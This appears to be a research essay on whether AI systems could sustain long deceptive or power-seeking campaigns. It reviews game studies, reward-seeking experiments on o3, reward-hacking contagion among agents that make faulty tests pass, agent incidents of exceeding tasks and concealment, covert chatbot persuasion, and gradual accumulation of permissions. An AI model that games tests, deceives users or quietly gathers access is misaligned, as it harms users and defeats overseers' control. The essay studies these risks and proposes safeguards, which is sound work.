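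Better organisation can make an agent more patient. *SAGA* (2026) reports that language models playing a similar game sacrifice city development before any other investment. The SAGA agent assigns each of the game's six parts, including war, technology and city development, to a separate controller with its own plan, so that an emergency in one part doesn't disrupt the others. It developed its cities significantly better than all five of the language-model systems it was compared with. It also draws lessons from each game, and its fifth game was better than its first on all four maps. The weakness that Andrews and colleagues found may therefore come partly from how developers set up the agents.

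Programs trained by playing against themselves can already play long games very well. In Generals.io, players spread across a map they can only partly see, and the land they take produces more troops. A player wins by capturing the enemy's general, so players accumulate land and troops to prepare for a decisive move. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

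Stratego adds concealment, because each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. Whoever captures the other's flag wins. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of human experts, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but the best human players remained stronger. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). It cost only a few thousand dollars to train, and it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

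Good play in such a game includes bluffing, and a program can learn to bluff without any wish to deceive. Suppose a player advances a hidden piece. If the opponent retreats, the player gains 1. If the opponent attacks, the player gains 2 when the piece is strong and loses 2 when it is weak. Let *b* be the share of advances that are bluffs with weak pieces. On average, attacking costs the opponent

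2 × (1 − *b*) − 2 × *b* = 2 − 4*b*

while retreating always costs 1. The two are equal when *b* is one quarter. A player who bluffs less often than this could gain by bluffing more, because the opponent should always retreat. One who bluffs more often will lose, because the opponent should always attack. A program rewarded only for winning will therefore tend towards bluffing a quarter of the time, in the same way that it learns which pieces to protect.

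Ataraxos looks up to 40 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, so it can prepare a deception well in advance. It can do this partly because it has played 163 million games against itself under fixed rules. An AI system in a ministry would have no such practice, and its opponents could change the rules.

### Ability and inclination

The experiments that measured deception mostly looked at short periods:

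| Study | Period over which it measured deception | What the deception could achieve | How the game invited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | One turn | An advantage on a particular move | The rules allow broken promises |
| Duffy and colleagues | The next set of orders | Often unclear, and some cases were probably errors | The rules allow broken promises |
| Shi and colleagues | One round | A better result in that round | Separate plan, announcement and action |
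| Ellawela | Several missions | Trust to use in later sabotage | The role requires it |
| Payne | Each turn, with patterns across the game | Surprise or a better reputation | Separate signal and action, with rewards for escalation |

All of this is weak evidence about what AI systems want. In a game that rewards lying, a system should lie whether or not it would deceive its users, just as honest people bluff at poker. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would deceive its users for its own ends. If a deceptive model would lie in 95 per cent of games as an impostor, and a harmless one in 90 per cent, seeing the model lie raises the estimate only to 10.5 per cent. A lie the model had no assigned reason to tell would be stronger evidence. If a deceptive model would tell such a lie 20 per cent of the time, and a harmless one 1 per cent, seeing one raises the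 estimate from 10 per cent to 69 per cent.

Among Us provides a partial test, because crew members have little reason to lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting deception, used statements from games between seven models, including versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Crew members lied so rarely that the researchers had to produce all 1,616 examples of crew members lying by telling the same models to assert a particular falsehood. In these games, the models seldom lied unless their role or instructions called for it.

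This is only partly reassuring. The models in Shi and colleagues' games also behaved differently when the incentives changed, and a model that lies whenever lying is rewarded could be dangerous in a job that rewards it. A company might create such a job by accident if it rewards sales or fast approvals. The important question is whether a model still treats honesty as a constraint when a lie would help it and nobody has given it a role that permits lying.

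Games are better evidence of a model's ability than of its motives. A model that earns trust for two missions and then betrays it has shown that it can do so, whatever its reasons. Failure is harder to interpret, because it may result from the prompt or set-up. A different prompt tripled Devstral-Small's wins, and a different set-up improved long-term investment in Civilization-type games. The results therefore show the minimum the models can do, and many of the models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. So far, the specialised programs have shown the most patience, while the language models, which organisations use for ordinary work, have shown deception mostly over a few turns.

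Researchers could test inclination more directly by adapting Diplomacy. They could instruct each agent to keep every promise, then record its private plans from the first turn in a diary like the one Duffy and colleagues' agents already keep. If an agent wrote on turn 5 that it planned to break a promise and then broke it on turn 20, that would be evidence of patient deception against its instructions. Researchers would also need to check whether the agent still did this when it had no chance of winning, since it might otherwise be deceiving others only to win.

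## Whether AI systems could sustain a long campaign outside games

A saboteur in Avalon has to be patient for two missions. An AI system that gained power in a ministry position by position might have to be patient for years, through thousands of separate sessions and several new versions of itself. It would need:

- aims that last from one session and one version to the next
- memory of what earlier sessions achieved
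- coordination with other copies
- small gains that last long enough to add up

The no-planner view needs only the last of these. Recent experiments have tested parts of the list separately.

### Aims that outlast a task

Models trained by trial and reward may learn to seek high scores from the automated grader, even against their developers' wishes. This is hard to detect because the grader normally rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's preferences from the developers' by changing what models believed about them. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents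 with the preferences swapped.

They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

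The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided with the grader more often on coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend varied between tests. All the tests involved coding, and the effect may depend on how developers train a model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it.

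Even a strong preference for the grader may not last beyond the current task. A model that only wants a high score today would side with the grader in this experiment, and so would one that wants high scores so that developers will leave its other aims alone, but only the second has a reason to prepare for next year. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that want reward on the current task from those that want developers to keep deploying them, which is a longer-lasting aim. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* thinks models of both kinds would probably have more limited aims than a schemer, which behaves well in training to gain power later.

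Mathematics can help answer which of these aims training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during training. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model.

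An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 per cent of attempts and succeeds in 60 per cent of those. In another 20 per cent, it uses a trick that suits only one kind of task and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. In the remaining 60 per cent, it does the work without either approach and succeeds half the time. Each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its success. Each kind of task has its own trick, while thinking about the grader helps with all of them.

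| Ten rounds of training | Thinks about the grader | Uses the trick | Just does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one kind of task | 9% | 86% | 4% |
| One round on each of ten kinds | 58% | 14% | 28% |

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. If training only changes how common each behaviour is, the equation is

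change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*

Here *z* is how strongly a behaviour shows the trait, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that behaviour, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. In a small simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action, a trait that tended to accompany good actions also became more common. Patience could spread this way if the models that plan furthest ahead also do the best work. The same process can also spread traits that developers want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial behaviour, and the improvements carried over to other areas and persisted under adversarial pressure.

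A model may not have a single set of aims. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a current model that talks to users does not control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who worked sincerely for good relations and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. If Yudkowsky is right, a model could apologise sincerely for an action and then repeat it without planning to deceive anyone. It would also be poorly suited to a campaign that required its words and actions to serve one purpose for years.

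### Memory and coordination

Researchers know more about how bad behaviour spreads between AI agents than about whether agents can pursue a common plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told it not to write code aimed at the test, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

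Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

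Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheating began to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

This kind of contagion requires much less coordination than a shared plan. The agents in a network were all stuck on the same problem, and they found a way past it in a neighbour's code. None of them had to accept a worse result so that another agent could gain, or do one part of a job that others would finish later. In a separate experiment, agents cheated just as often whether or not the cheater posted a message recommending the cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the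 rule.

A test of planning would give agents different tasks and let one of them lower its own score to get another agent access that would be useful only several tasks later. If agents did this repeatedly without being told to, that would be evidence that they shared an aim.

Contagion could still matter in the joint revolt that Christiano describes, where each defection makes the next more likely. Vaid's agents copied a method and did not have to judge whether a revolt would succeed, but a few early defections might spread in a similar way. Vaid found that honest agents could slow the spread by speaking up early. With one cheater in a team's record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and two after two warnings. When a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. Rejecting cheats helped only partly.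 An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

Two of the experiments also tested memory. When a new problem came up in the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The tendency therefore depended mostly on the conversation. But the first agents had no reason to recruit their successors, and a system with a long-term plan might write its notes to do so. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once, in a single copy, to spread to others through persistent memory, shared context or further training.

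Agents have also helped one another outside experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on outside websites in 2026. The messages it described concerned tasks that people had assigned, so they show coordination on a job but not a shared long-term aim. One explanation is over-persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing a task when it should stop. Reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on related incidents partly support this, because the companies attributed them to operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard or impossible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. However, an earlier Fortune (2026) article reported that OpenAI called one of the website incidents a case of misalignment.

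An agent that won't give up can do damage without wanting power, so the incidents would not be harmless even if over-persistence explained them. Some agents have also concealed what they did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that covers several developers, listed 25 cases by June 2026 in which an agent exceeded its task and acted deceptively. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, but the list predates several of OpenAI's disclosures.

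### Whether slow influence adds up

Katja Grace's imaginary AI system spread its taste for red stripes by treating it as normal in conversations with billions of people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a similar method with 3,160 registered voters. The voters first used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

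| | Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The effect of covert persuasion on support for the payment was too small to distinguish from zero. This is partly because the subject never came up in conversation for 40 per cent of the people in that group, although the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create openings. But the people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and their views shifted no more. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

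Opinions also tend to drift back. In an earlier part of the study, the chatbot presented a favourable view of social media to some people. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later 0.101 remained, or 60 per cent. At that rate, about 16 per cent of a change in opinion fades each week. If a chatbot pushes equally hard every week, the total effect approaches

weekly gain / share lost each week

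which here is about 6.4 times the effect of a single week, however long the campaign lasts. The estimate is rough, since the margin of error on the later figure is large and opinions on other subjects may fade more slowly.

The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased than the others did and were less inclined to keep using it, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers.

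AI systems are very good at persuasion once a conversation is about the right subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, mostly on British policy questions. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

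Much of the AI systems' advantage came from the amount of information they gave. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received about eight hours of coaching. Giving less information may also help explain why the covert chatbot did so badly. In a typical conversation where it raised basic income, the sentences that mentioned the subject came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

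One direct attempt changed opinions far more than eight weeks of small ones, which counts against the positional view. But an AI adviser in a ministry would not have to wait for a chance to raise the subject. Officials who ask it which supplier to choose want a long and detailed argument about suppliers. Its position would be closer to that of the open persuader, although officials know their subject better than most voters do and can ask someone else. The covert chatbot had also been given a deliberately cautious instruction, and a model trained to persuade might have done better.

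The positional view relies mainly on dependence and access, which neither study measured. An official who comes to doubt an AI system's advice may still be unable to do the work without it. Permissions, unlike opinions, also last until somebody cancels them. If an office grants an AI system one new permission a month and cancels 2 per cent of the existing ones each month, the system will have about 35 after five years, and the total will approach 50. If the office cancels 16 per cent a month, the total will level off at about six.

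Researchers could test this with a trial like the one on basic income. They could give a hundred offices the same AI agent and, in half of them, have it ask for wider access whenever that would help with its work. After six months they would count the agent's permissions in each office, then remove it for a week and measure how much work still got done. If the agents that asked had gained access that managers left in place and that the offices could no longer do without, small gains would have added up as the positional view predicts.

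### When a new model takes over

A campaign that outlasted one model would need successors with the same aims. Aims might pass from one model to the next because developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied habits that Google's Gemini models seemed to inherit in this way, including confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Dropping some small sets of prompts from the training data did not remove these two habits, but keeping those prompts and having a different model answer them did.

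Inheritance can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines how a student model picks up preferences from a teacher's output even when that output seems unrelated to them. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's preference for red and scarlet grew more than its preference for vermilion. A plan to control a ministry is much more complex than a liking for a colour, and might be copied less accurately. If each new version had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the plan, about a third of such campaigns would survive five replacements.

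Running many copies of an AI system wouldn't make a campaign safer for it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the copies of an agent as a lineage, which can include successive versions. The copies follow the same policy and face the same situation, so adding copies does not spread the risk that people will discard them all. More copies also mean more chances of a mistake. If each of 1,000 copies had a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the plan in a year, the chance that at least one did would be 63 per cent. The developer could then withdraw the whole model.

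Frequent replacement also sets a deadline, like those in GPT-5.2's crisis games. This makes patient campaigns harder but could encourage early, poorly prepared ones, which should be easier to stop unless the model is already in a position to do serious damage.

A model's successor usually inherits the access that the model has gained, whatever aims either of them has. If each new version independently had a 5 per cent chance of having aims of its own, the chance that at least one of ten versions did would be about 40 per cent. Such a version would not have needed to plan or wait for the access it inherited.

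A company can make this less likely by cancelling an AI system's permissions whenever it installs a new model and requiring staff to justify each permission again. The changeover is also a convenient time to test whether staff can still do the work without AI.
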